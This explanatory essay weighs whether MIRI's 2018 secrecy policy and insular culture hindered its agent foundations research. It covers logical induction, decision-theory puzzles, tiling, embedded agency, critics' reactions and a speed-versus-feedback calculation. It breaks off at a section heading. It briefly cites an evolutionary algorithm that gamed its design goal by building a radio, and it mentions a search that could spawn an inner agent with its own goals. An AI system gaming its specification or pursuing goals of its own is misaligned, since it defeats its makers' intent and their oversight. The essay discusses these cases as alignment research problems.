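# Did secrecy and insularity hold back MIRI's agent foundations research?

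## What was MIRI's agent foundations research, and what was kept private?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. From 2013 to 2024 its staff included a small group who studied what an agent is and how it should reason, make decisions and trust the successors it builds, work that MIRI came to call agent foundations. The group hoped to turn AI alignment, the task of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend, into a well-posed problem. In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research private by default, and at the end of June 2024 it parted ways with the agent foundations team. Critics, some of them former staff, say secrecy and a small, inward-looking culture cut the program off from feedback, collaborators and credit. Others say the problems were too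 hard or the theory was wrong, regardless of how the group ran itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organization turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear thinking. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

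### The 2014 agenda

MIRI set out the program in a technical report, which it released with six supporting papers on 23 December 2014, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Nate Soares, later MIRI's executive director, and Benya Fallenstein wrote the report. The name "agent foundations" dates from 2016, when MIRI retitled the report to distinguish it from a second agenda.

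In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They spent most of the report on reliability because they thought it offered the most questions that people could work on right away. They also chose only problems that few others were studying, that nobody could safely hand over to a future AI, and that would help with aligned systems in particular, not intelligent systems in general. That last restriction is in slight tension with MIRI's later worry that the same kind of work might produce a capabilities insight, meaning an idea that helps people build more powerful AI, whether or not that AI is safer.

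Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why they did mathematics about machines that do not exist. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches a tree of possible moves and backtracks from bad ones. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for general intelligence, and wanted them early, because they did not trust testing alone. They cited an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

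This kind of research produces definitions, theorems and clearer questions. MIRI later called this "deconfusion", which means making a subject clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. Outsiders have trouble judging whether work meets that standard, and this difficulty is behind much of the dispute about MIRI's record.

### The main problems

**Reasoning about unproved mathematics.** How likely is it that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7? Anyone who has not computed the digit would sensibly answer ten percent. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, point out that standard probability theory has no room for this answer. Arithmetic alone fixes the digit. So if it is a 7, the claim that it is a 7 follows from any statement whatever, 1 + 1 = 2 included. And under the laws of probability a statement can never be more probable than something it implies:

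If A ⇒ B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

A reasoner who obeyed these laws perfectly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner would have to assign zero probability to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory thus describes reasoners who already know every logical consequence of what they believe.

Logical induction is a way around this, modeled on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process proves theorems one after another, so traders gradually find out what their shares are worth. The prices count as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time (reasonably fast) can make unlimited profits while risking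 only a limited sum.

Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader could sell a share each time. About one share in ten would cost the trader a dollar, so the average profit would be about 20 cents a share, and the total would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot allow this, so if no fast method predicts the distant digits, the prices must settle near 10 cents.

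Garrabrant and his co-authors found a computable algorithm that meets the criterion, and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many other good properties, including beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit and a justified trust in its own future opinions. They acknowledged that the algorithm wastes resources, does not decide what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the limit or after a very long time. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

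**Decision theory.** Picking the action with the best result means working out what would happen after each possible action. This is hard to define for a deterministic program, which will take exactly one action, because it is unclear what "would happen" if the program did something that it provably does not do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly an agent's reasoning can fail as a result, using the example of a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

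The agent knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5, although one would expect it to take the 10.

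The cause is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". By the theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P outright:

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the 5, because 5 is more than 0. That would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic a false premise implies anything. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's own logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the 5, and giving it more time to think would not help.

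The 2014 agenda has a second puzzle of the same family, in which an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the agent should defect, because neither player's move can physically affect the other's. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, and both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for this logical link, but they could not say whether the link extends to the same algorithm written in another programming language, or to one that matches the agent's choice 98 percent of the time.

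**Tiling** is the problem of when an AI system that modifies itself or builds a more capable successor can trust the new system to keep the properties the original cares about. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, asks more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. The original system can't check what its successor would do in every situation, since that would require being as clever as the successor, so it needs general reasons to trust it.

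An agent's natural reason to trust its successor would be that "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to build agents that think this way and ran into what MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on formal proof therefore cannot prove the soundness of a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Progress on this has been slow. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he had no positive result for such agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch what they describe as basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

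**Agents inside the world they model.** Demski and Garrabrant introduce this problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the entire game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself. Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well but have no comparable theory of agents like Emmy. The standard model of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learner, which considers every computable environment and chooses actions with high expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could never exist inside one of the environments it considers.

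Suppose someone gives a system the goal of making as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the system's best model of the world is quantum-mechanical, with no simple atoms in it, someone has to specify what in that model counts as diamond. MIRI's agenda called this problem ontology identification and left it open.

Demski and Garrabrant treated decision theory, world-models and trust in successors as parts of a single subject, embedded agency. They gave equal weight to the problem of running a powerful search without accidentally creating another agent inside it with its own goals. This problem was not among the agenda's main topics.

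### Two other programs

MIRI has had more than one research program, and accounts of its secrecy often conflate them. In July 2016 it announced a machine learning agenda on how to specify objectives for learning systems and keep their behavior in line with their operators' interests. MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between this agenda and its 2014 one (*New paper*, 2016).

The program most relevant to this question began the next year. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the organization's senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected. By the end of that year, MIRI (2017) had told donors that it had started to explore "new research directions", a phrase that became the program's name for lack of a better one.

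MIRI (2018), a post under Soares's byline, gave the fullest public description of the new research directions. The work grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious strand was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization. Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time to reduce a system's errors, and the resulting systems are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Researchers also looked for parts of cognition that they could make transparent, and ran software experiments on alignment problems that nobody had yet put into a computational setting. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about the code in terms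 of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies the expressions a program may contain. Soares called the research "blue sky" and warned that it would not be used for tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon.

The two programs differed in method and staffing. Agent foundations needed what the post called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, whereas the new research directions had room for good engineers. Outsiders could also see less of the new work, because MIRI declined to release its technical details.

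People understandably conflate agent foundations with the newer research, though the two were distinct. Both aimed at deconfusion, and Soares told readers who were not excited by logical inductors that they probably would not like the new work either. He also reported that, while concentrating on the new directions, he stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which was part of agent foundations. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

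Treating agent foundations and MIRI's new research directions as one program distorts the assessment. When MIRI's leaders said in December 2020 that a project had "largely failed", they meant the new research directions. Someone who applies that statement to agent foundations will blame secrecy for the failure of a program whose central papers were public.

### What the policy covered

MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in the same 2018 post. Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's reasons were mainly speed, concentration and the fear that its research could lead to insights that advance AI capabilities. As worded, the policy applied to results "discovered within MIRI", with no exemption for agent foundations.

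MIRI was already cautious about releasing results before 2018. The 2018 post quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that the group "tried paranoidly" to satisfy itself that logical induction was not dangerous before publishing it, and did something similar with an earlier decision theory. In 2018 the default changed, so that researchers needed a reason to release a result rather than a reason to hold it back.

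Agent foundations work still appeared in public. *Embedded Agency* was published as a paper in February 2019. Work from 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism (MIRI, 2020). Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without fixing in advance where the agent stops and its environment begins. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. Demski also contributed several essays on probability and decision theory.

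In the same update, MIRI said it had been running many other programs alongside the new research directions, and that most of that work was nondisclosed by default too. It described its public-facing work as generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". MIRI did not break this down by program, so outsiders cannot tell how much agent foundations research was kept private. Some of it probably was. Demski, whose main research topic was tiling, wrote after leaving that his time at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out on "highly secretive work".

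Agent foundations research was therefore partly open. Secrecy cannot explain whatever went wrong with logical induction or embedded agency after publication. It could still have deprived the same researchers of criticism on drafts, failed attempts and half-formed ideas, when criticism is often most useful.

### From 2013 to 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Agent foundations becomes MIRI's main focus. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff circulate their paper on tiling agents after workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. |
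| December 2014 | MIRI releases the agent foundations agenda. |
| July 2016 | MIRI announces its machine-learning agenda, which is to take about half of its research time. |
| September 2016 | Garrabrant and colleagues publish *Logical Induction*. |
| 2017 | MIRI begins the new research directions, which become its primary focus until 2020. |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces the nondisclosed-by-default policy. |
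| February 2019 | Demski and Garrabrant publish *Embedded Agency* as a paper. |
| December 2020 | MIRI reports that the new research directions have largely failed and scales them back. |
| 2021–2022 | MIRI looks for better plans and supports both programs on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team keeps its size, but MIRI makes no effort to expand it. |
| 2023 | MIRI turns toward policy and public communication. |
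| June 2024 | The agent foundations team leaves MIRI. |

MIRI (2024) said it parted ways with the team because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored it, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but decided against both. They called the team's work "stellar" and did not mention secrecy. In 2026, Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Garrabrant and two others would continue the research at Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include former members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

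### The alleged losses and Soares's explanations

Critics of MIRI allege that it lost feedback, collaborators and credit. Feedback here means outside criticism that exposes a mistake or suggests a better line of work in time to act on it. Collaborators are people who would have worked on the problems with MIRI's researchers, either from their own institutions or as new staff. Credit is recognition for results from other researchers and funders.

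MIRI foresaw much of this. In its 2018 post, it predicted that the policy would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, reduce the insights and feedback it got from visitors and remote scholars, and make fundraising more difficult. It expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" but thought faster research would outweigh them. It did not list scholarly credit among them. The closest item was its concern that donors would struggle to judge work they could not see.

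Insularity, meaning reliance on a small circle for ideas, criticism, recruits and approval, could cause all of these losses even in a group that published everything it wrote. MIRI's critics complain of both secrecy and insularity, so evidence that a paper was public does not settle whether anyone outside the circle had a real chance to influence it.

These charges can be weighed against the explanations Soares gave in December 2020 for the failure of the new research directions. He was uncertain whether to blame "implementation failures on our part", the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. If execution was poor, a better-run effort with the same ideas would have got further. Most self-inflicted losses, meaning those that a different policy, culture or management could have avoided, would probably fall under this explanation. If the domain was too hard, a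 well-managed and well-connected group would have failed too. This intrinsic difficulty accounts for the part of the lack of progress that would have remained under any reasonable policy and culture.

A flawed theory is harder to classify. If MIRI's ideas about how to build alignable AI were mistaken, no amount of competent work could have made them succeed. Research groups often back wrong theories, and MIRI could have done so while working in public. But MIRI took about three years to give up on this one, and if outside critics would have found the flaw sooner, the secrecy policy caused some of that delay. Soares was speaking only about the private program. His explanations can be applied, with some caution, to agent foundations, where many of the same people pursued related ideas under partly different conditions.

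## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default?

When MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy on 22 November 2018, Soares wrote that he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that would lead any rational person to the same strategy. But MIRI did predict that, even allowing for the policy's drawbacks, it would see "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". It based this prediction on several reasons, some much stronger than others.

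### Where the idea came from

Parts of the case were at least five years old. In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three outsiders to argue about strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

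Yudkowsky also disagreed with Steinhardt and Amodei about how to get academics to work on alignment. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured the people who could do that from a plain description but did not intend to rely on them. He thought MIRI would have to "crispify" a problem, solving 50 or 80 percent of it, before it could hand the rest to anyone else.

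Yudkowsky also doubted that general publication would do much good, even if people understood the results. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" on the brink of destroying the world and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought a safe system could come only from a project that had been far more concerned with safety from the start, though that project need not be MIRI's. Karnofsky then asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own safe AI or about "putting out public goods", meaning results that anyone could use.

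By 2017 MIRI's strategy had moved some way toward the first of these, though someone else might do the building. Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, quoted a summary of that strategy in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI hoped that an unusually careful project would get far enough ahead of its rivals to have time for safety work. Such a project would need, among other things, "research closure", which roughly means keeping its findings to itself. MIRI planned to share its own insights with leading or up-and-coming developers, most of whom it was on good terms with. Anyone who thinks AI might turn out well this way has little reason to publish for the whole world and some reason to keep their work private.

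### The argument in 2018

The 2018 argument starts from the need to work quickly. MIRI's leaders thought AGI was a likely cause of existential catastrophe, did not know when it would arrive, and were alarmed at the recent pace of machine learning. They also believed that deconfusion must happen largely in sequence, because researchers cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. If so, adding many more researchers would not speed up the work proportionally, and the time of the few people already doing it was valuable.

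Soares did not think MIRI should spend those hours on outreach. He estimated that attempts to persuade people and build the field already made up a large majority of the world's research activity motivated by AGI safety, and he thought MIRI's comparative advantage was in attacking the central problems directly. He also thought the history of science showed that small communities often clear up a confusion first, and that their ideas spread quickly once the concepts are coherent. As an example, he said a 14-year-old could now read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and learn to avoid mistakes that serious thinkers were making in 1998.

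Soares thought most scientists could reasonably wait until MIRI's ideas were better developed. He compared its work at the time, at best, to the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams that Michael Faraday needed to pass on his intuitions about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and Soares did not expect them to. He repeatedly found that people who had read MIRI's papers had deeply misunderstood why MIRI wrote them. He partly blamed academic publishing, since he knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main result is that its authors are less confused than before. Such results tend to sound obvious once someone has stated them.

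The comparison with Faraday supports MIRI's case less than it seems to. By MIRI's own account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notes private until he could condense them himself, he might have waited forever, because he lacked the mathematics. Soares could reply that someone at MIRI would do what Maxwell did, but a group of MIRI's size had no particular reason to expect that.

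Soares argued that secrecy helps researchers focus, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He wrote that people do not realize how much effort they spend imagining how their research will look to others until they have spent a long time in a closed room with a promise that nothing will leave it. He pointed to early-stage scientists who worked alone or far from their colleagues, and to startup founders who found "stealth mode" useful. His examples are subject to selection bias, because historians pay much more attention to the solitary researchers who succeeded than to those who spent decades on a mistake.

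**Capabilities insights.** MIRI hoped to eventually find a principled theory of how to build powerful AI systems that people can aim at chosen tasks. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show how such a theory might or might not also help people build powerful systems that nobody can aim.

In one case, the theory turns out to resemble interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores a number such as the square root of 2 as a single rounded value, and rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic stores two numbers, say 1.41421 and 1.41422, and guarantees that the true value lies between them. It took careful thought to invent, but it does not make calculations faster, so discovering it would not speed up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends. If insights about alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

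In the other case, the theory resembles probability theory. Nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that sorts them without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. Someone deciding whether to publish the basic theorems of probability could not have foreseen any of this. If insights about alignment are like probability theory, publishing them is much less clearly good.

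Soares considered both cases plausible and did not say which was more likely. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing results and accept "potentially very long delays".

**Self-censorship.** The last reason was that researchers who expect to work in public tend to avoid even thinking of alignment ideas that might lead to more capable AI, because checking where each idea might lead would take a lot of time. MIRI feared that researchers were avoiding "a reasonably wide swath" of possible ideas in this way, perhaps including most of the deep ones. Under the new policy, they could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues, and would have to decide whether it was safe only if someone wanted to release it.

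### Which reasons depend on danger

| Reason for privacy | Does the research have to be dangerous? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders gain little from half-formed ideas | No |
| Explaining ideas takes time away from research | No |
| Thinking about an audience distracts researchers | No |
| The research may lead to capabilities insights | Yes, or at least possibly dangerous |
| Researchers censor their own thoughts | No, but they have to fear that it is |

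The reasons that do not depend on danger support a weaker policy than the one MIRI adopted. If papers take too long to write, researchers can write fewer of them. They can still show a rough proof to a friend at a university or answer a visitor's question, which takes almost no effort. Donald Hobson made a similar suggestion within days of the announcement, in reply to *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018), which linked to the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong. He said that MIRI could put "any rough scraps" online once it was confident that they were safe, and that dedicated readers would still go through them.

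The need for focus could justify some secrecy, because people may talk freely in a closed room only if they trust that nobody will repeat what they say. But that promise could expire after a few months. MIRI could justify keeping a finished, easily shared idea inside the organization for years only if publishing it was dangerous, or if MIRI feared it might be.

Even so, MIRI's later conduct suggests that explaining its thinking did take time from other valuable work. In 2022, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger explained why MIRI was now trying to share more of its thinking. Part of the reason was that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing on alignment research themselves, so they had fewer other valuable uses for their time. He also said that MIRI had become more hopeful about what candid conversation in the larger community could achieve.

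### "Not useful yet" and "possibly dangerous"

Soares told readers that MIRI's ideas had no practical use for people building AI, but also that it was reasonable to worry that the ideas would help people build it. Together, these claims can make MIRI sound as if it wants credit for important work without publishing it.

MIRI reasonably answered that the uses of an insight are hard to foresee. Soares wrote that it is very hard to know what ideas may follow five or ten years after a given one. A theorem can be useless to every engineer today and still be a step toward something powerful, as the example of probability theory shows. The two statements do not contradict each other because they are about different times.

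But the same uncertainty applies to benefits. If nobody can tell what an insight will lead to, nobody can rule out that it will help an alignment researcher elsewhere. MIRI treated distant harms as a reason for delay but was not very worried about forgoing distant benefits. It would have to justify this difference, and could do so in at least two ways. First, publication is irreversible, while a group that waits can still publish later and can choose whom to tell. Soares wanted to keep that choice, including the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups. Second, very few people could use the insights for safety. The 2018 post lists only three other teams dedicated to technical alignment, at Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whereas far more people worked on making AI more capable.

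Neither point is decisive. Soares himself observed that the longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. If even sympathetic readers misunderstood logical induction, engineers with no interest in alignment were unlikely to do much with it.

Haste and danger are also strongest as reasons under different timelines. If AGI is only a few years away and will come from existing deep learning methods, MIRI has good reason to hurry, but, as Soares conceded, its theories have little time to influence capabilities, so the danger is smaller. If AGI is decades away, the danger is greater, but MIRI is in less of a hurry and outside researchers have longer to contribute. Soares replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and that he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines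 were short. That is a fair reason to hedge, but the two reasons still don't both apply at full strength.

### The evidence for self-censorship

If MIRI's researchers were avoiding most of the deep ideas, removing that inhibition could be worth losing a lot of feedback. The argument for speed therefore depends heavily on this claim, but the evidence for it is thin.

As evidence, MIRI cited reports from researchers, including Soares, that they flinched away from insights whose implications they had not examined. MIRI had also tried closed retreats and closed research rooms, where everyone knew that nobody would share the ideas outside "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers said they could think more freely there and their brainstorming went further and wider.

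Self-reports are worth something here, because it is hard to see how anyone else could notice a thought that a researcher did not have. But MIRI gave no numbers and described no comparison. A retreat also takes people away from email and errands and gives them days with colleagues who care about the same problem, so a retreat without secrecy might have helped them just as much. Even a closed room in the office removes both the worry about speeding up AI and the worry about looking foolish. A few weeks of privacy is enough for a researcher who is afraid of looking foolish, but one who is afraid of speeding up AI needs confidence that a dangerous idea will stay private for good.

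Moreover, the researchers reported freer thinking, which doesn't necessarily mean better results. A wider-ranging brainstorming session will produce more bad ideas as well as more good ones, and someone has to sort them. MIRI could have compared the work from closed and open retreats after a year or two, though with so few researchers it would have been hard to learn much.

MIRI may also have made the inhibition worse. Soares wrote that many insights near alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", partly because of the "conservative security mindset" that MIRI tried to encourage. Researchers who learn to treat every idea as suspect will find it hard to think in public. This was an unfortunate side effect of appropriate caution if the danger was real, but if MIRI overestimated the danger, it was using secrecy to relieve an inhibition that its own culture had partly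 created.

The claim about walls inside researchers' heads got a little support from outside. Ben Pace, another LessWrong commenter, called it more surprising than the other claims and asked whether it matched people's experience. David Manheim answered under Bensinger's post that it did. He wrote that people who work on preventing biological attacks avoid discussing some ideas in public because doing so could prompt bad actors to look into them, and that keeping walls between what one thinks about and what one discusses "imposes a real cost". His example supports the claim, but it also shows a limit of MIRI's solution, because staff who could now speak freely to each other had to be more careful with everyone else.

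### The costs MIRI predicted

MIRI predicted two drawbacks besides the losses in recruiting, feedback and funding, and it indicated how much it expected each of the five to affect it.

| Predicted cost | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|
| Recruiting, including fewer chances to try out collaborations | To offset some of the loss |
| Helping outsiders: other researchers would no longer get useful insights as they arose | Not very worried at present |
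| Feedback from outside researchers | Probably to pay in full |
| Funding | Probably to pay in full |
| Overhead: the social costs and logistics of keeping research private | Probably to pay in full |

To offset the loss in recruiting, MIRI relied on personal contact. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and admitted only people a MIRI recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire. It also had a retraining program for programmers, six interns that summer, and a summer fellowship with 30 participants. These may well have been good ways to find staff, but they also made new recruits more likely to have already spent time with MIRI and absorbed its outlook. MIRI's efforts to make up for the effect of secrecy on recruiting could therefore have made it more insular.

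Soares worried little about the second cost because he thought few outsiders benefited from MIRI's work in progress. But he wrote that losing collaboration with the handful of researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems was "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He had little to offer them except an invitation to get in touch or join MIRI. Joining the projects that MIRI found most exciting meant moving to Berkeley.

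MIRI said that these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it considered outreach less of a comparative advantage and funding less of a bottleneck, so it thought it could accept them. It still needed donations. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported the policy and, in the next paragraph, announced a fundraiser with three matching campaigns. It also listed several new public posts on decision theory and related topics.

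### How much feedback could MIRI afford to lose?

MIRI never estimated the size of the speed-up or of the costs. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they trade off. Suppose privacy makes MIRI's researchers think 30 percent faster, so that their pace rises from 1 to 1.3. Suppose also that losing outside feedback reduces the pace of useful progress by some fraction *d*, because researchers repeat known mistakes or miss better approaches. The two effects cancel when

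1.3 × (1 − *d*) = 1, so *d* = 1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23.

A slowdown of about 23 percent therefore cancels a gain of 30 percent. In general, a slowdown of *g*/(1 + *g*) cancels a gain of *g*. If privacy made people think twice as fast, a slowdown of 50 percent would cancel the gain, and if it made them only 10 percent faster, a slowdown of about 9 percent would be enough.

Secrecy also slows research by weakening recruiting and adding overhead. If each of these reduces the pace by a further 10 percent, the pace before any loss of feedback is 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.05 times the original pace. A slowdown of just 5 percent from lost feedback would then leave MIRI no faster than before.

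A lack of feedback is also unlikely to slow a group at a steady rate. More often, the group spends months on an idea that an outsider would have recognized as bad in an afternoon. Over a three-year program, 23 percent is about eight months, so with these numbers the private team would lose its whole advantage if it spent longer than that on a dead end that public discussion would have helped it avoid.

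This calculation covers only speed. If MIRI's results were dangerous enough, secrecy could be worth it even if it slowed the research. But MIRI predicted a net gain in speed, which required a large self-censorship effect because Soares considered the benefits of focus modest. Whether outside feedback was worth 23 percent, or 5, depends on what critics would have contributed.

### Reactions at the time

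Responses on LessWrong were mostly friendly. Ben Pace thought the policy was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for a group that cared only about its own progress. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who wrote that working alone from 1945 to 1948 had given him confidence in his own ability and independence from the consensus. But Grothendieck was describing solitary work, which doesn't require keeping the results private.

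Other commenters under Bensinger's post raised drawbacks that MIRI had said little about. Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A student who might join MIRI in five years could spend those years reading its work and thinking along the right lines, but only if MIRI published that work. A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI agents do, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, though he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. John Maxwell thought alignment research could benefit from having several independent teams, provided that they were willing to combine their results. He compared this to a practice he attributed to NASA, in which three teams build the same software independently because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

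Maxwell also argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to change its environment to suit its preferences. He may have been wrong about how much this mattered, but he could raise the point only because MIRI had published a general description of its thinking. Outsiders could not criticize the technical details that MIRI withheld.

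The policy was more flexible than its wording suggested. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) announced that he was joining the organization and that his research would stay public by default, which MIRI had agreed was a reasonable exception. He strongly believed in collaborating with the wider safety and machine learning communities, and planned to keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere. One person replied that the policy existed "to enable researchers, not to annoy them", and that work should be public if everyone in the research program thought it obviously should be. The same person warned that incentives to publish would lead many people to call their work obviously safe too soon.

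Another commenter who replied to Hubinger was less sympathetic, and quoted advice he had given a friend looking for jobs in alignment: "Do not accept secrets lightly." He wrote that people who know secrets find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, because they might let something slip, and that they cannot give the true reasons for their beliefs. He thought almost all of them stop finding public discussion worth the trouble. MIRI had listed social drawbacks as part of its overhead, but this problem was bigger than that, because a researcher in that position may also withhold ideas that nobody needs to keep secret.

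Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organization to stop openly publishing all of its findings, and called the policy the most extreme reaction so far to worries about dangerous research. It attributed the decision to the fear of aiding an unchecked superintelligent machine and left out the less dramatic reasons, such as the time it takes to write papers. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns.

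Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for an AI research organization to have stopped publishing by default, if only because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are". But MIRI did not make such data easy to collect. It didn't say how it would measure the speed-up it expected or when it would review the policy. It had also begun the new research directions only a year earlier, so any change in its output could have come from the new research as easily as from the secrecy. Most of the output outsiders would want to compare was also now private.

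## How did outsiders judge the research while it was still published?

Many outsiders were unimpressed by agent foundations before MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in November 2018. Secrecy cannot explain that poor reception, so these early judgments give a baseline for estimating the harm the policy did.

### MIRI's publishing habits

Before 2018, MIRI often posted a paper on its website as a technical report before looking for a venue, and may not always have looked for one. According to MIRI's list of its papers, Soares posted *The Value Learning Problem* in January 2015 and revised it the next year for an ethics workshop at IJCAI, a major AI conference. He also revised a paper on realistic world models in 2016, but the list shows no conference or journal for it.

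Some of the work went through academic peer review. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a paper on self-reference at a theorem-proving conference in 2015. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein published a result in game theory at a well-regarded conference on uncertainty in AI.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) reprinted an email in which he predicted that new reviewers of one of MIRI's papers would sound like MIRI's earlier referees at IJCAI. He expected most to say that the paper was fairly well written and the mathematics correct, but that they could not tell whether the mathematics had been hard, what problem the paper was meant to solve, or what use the result had.

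### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

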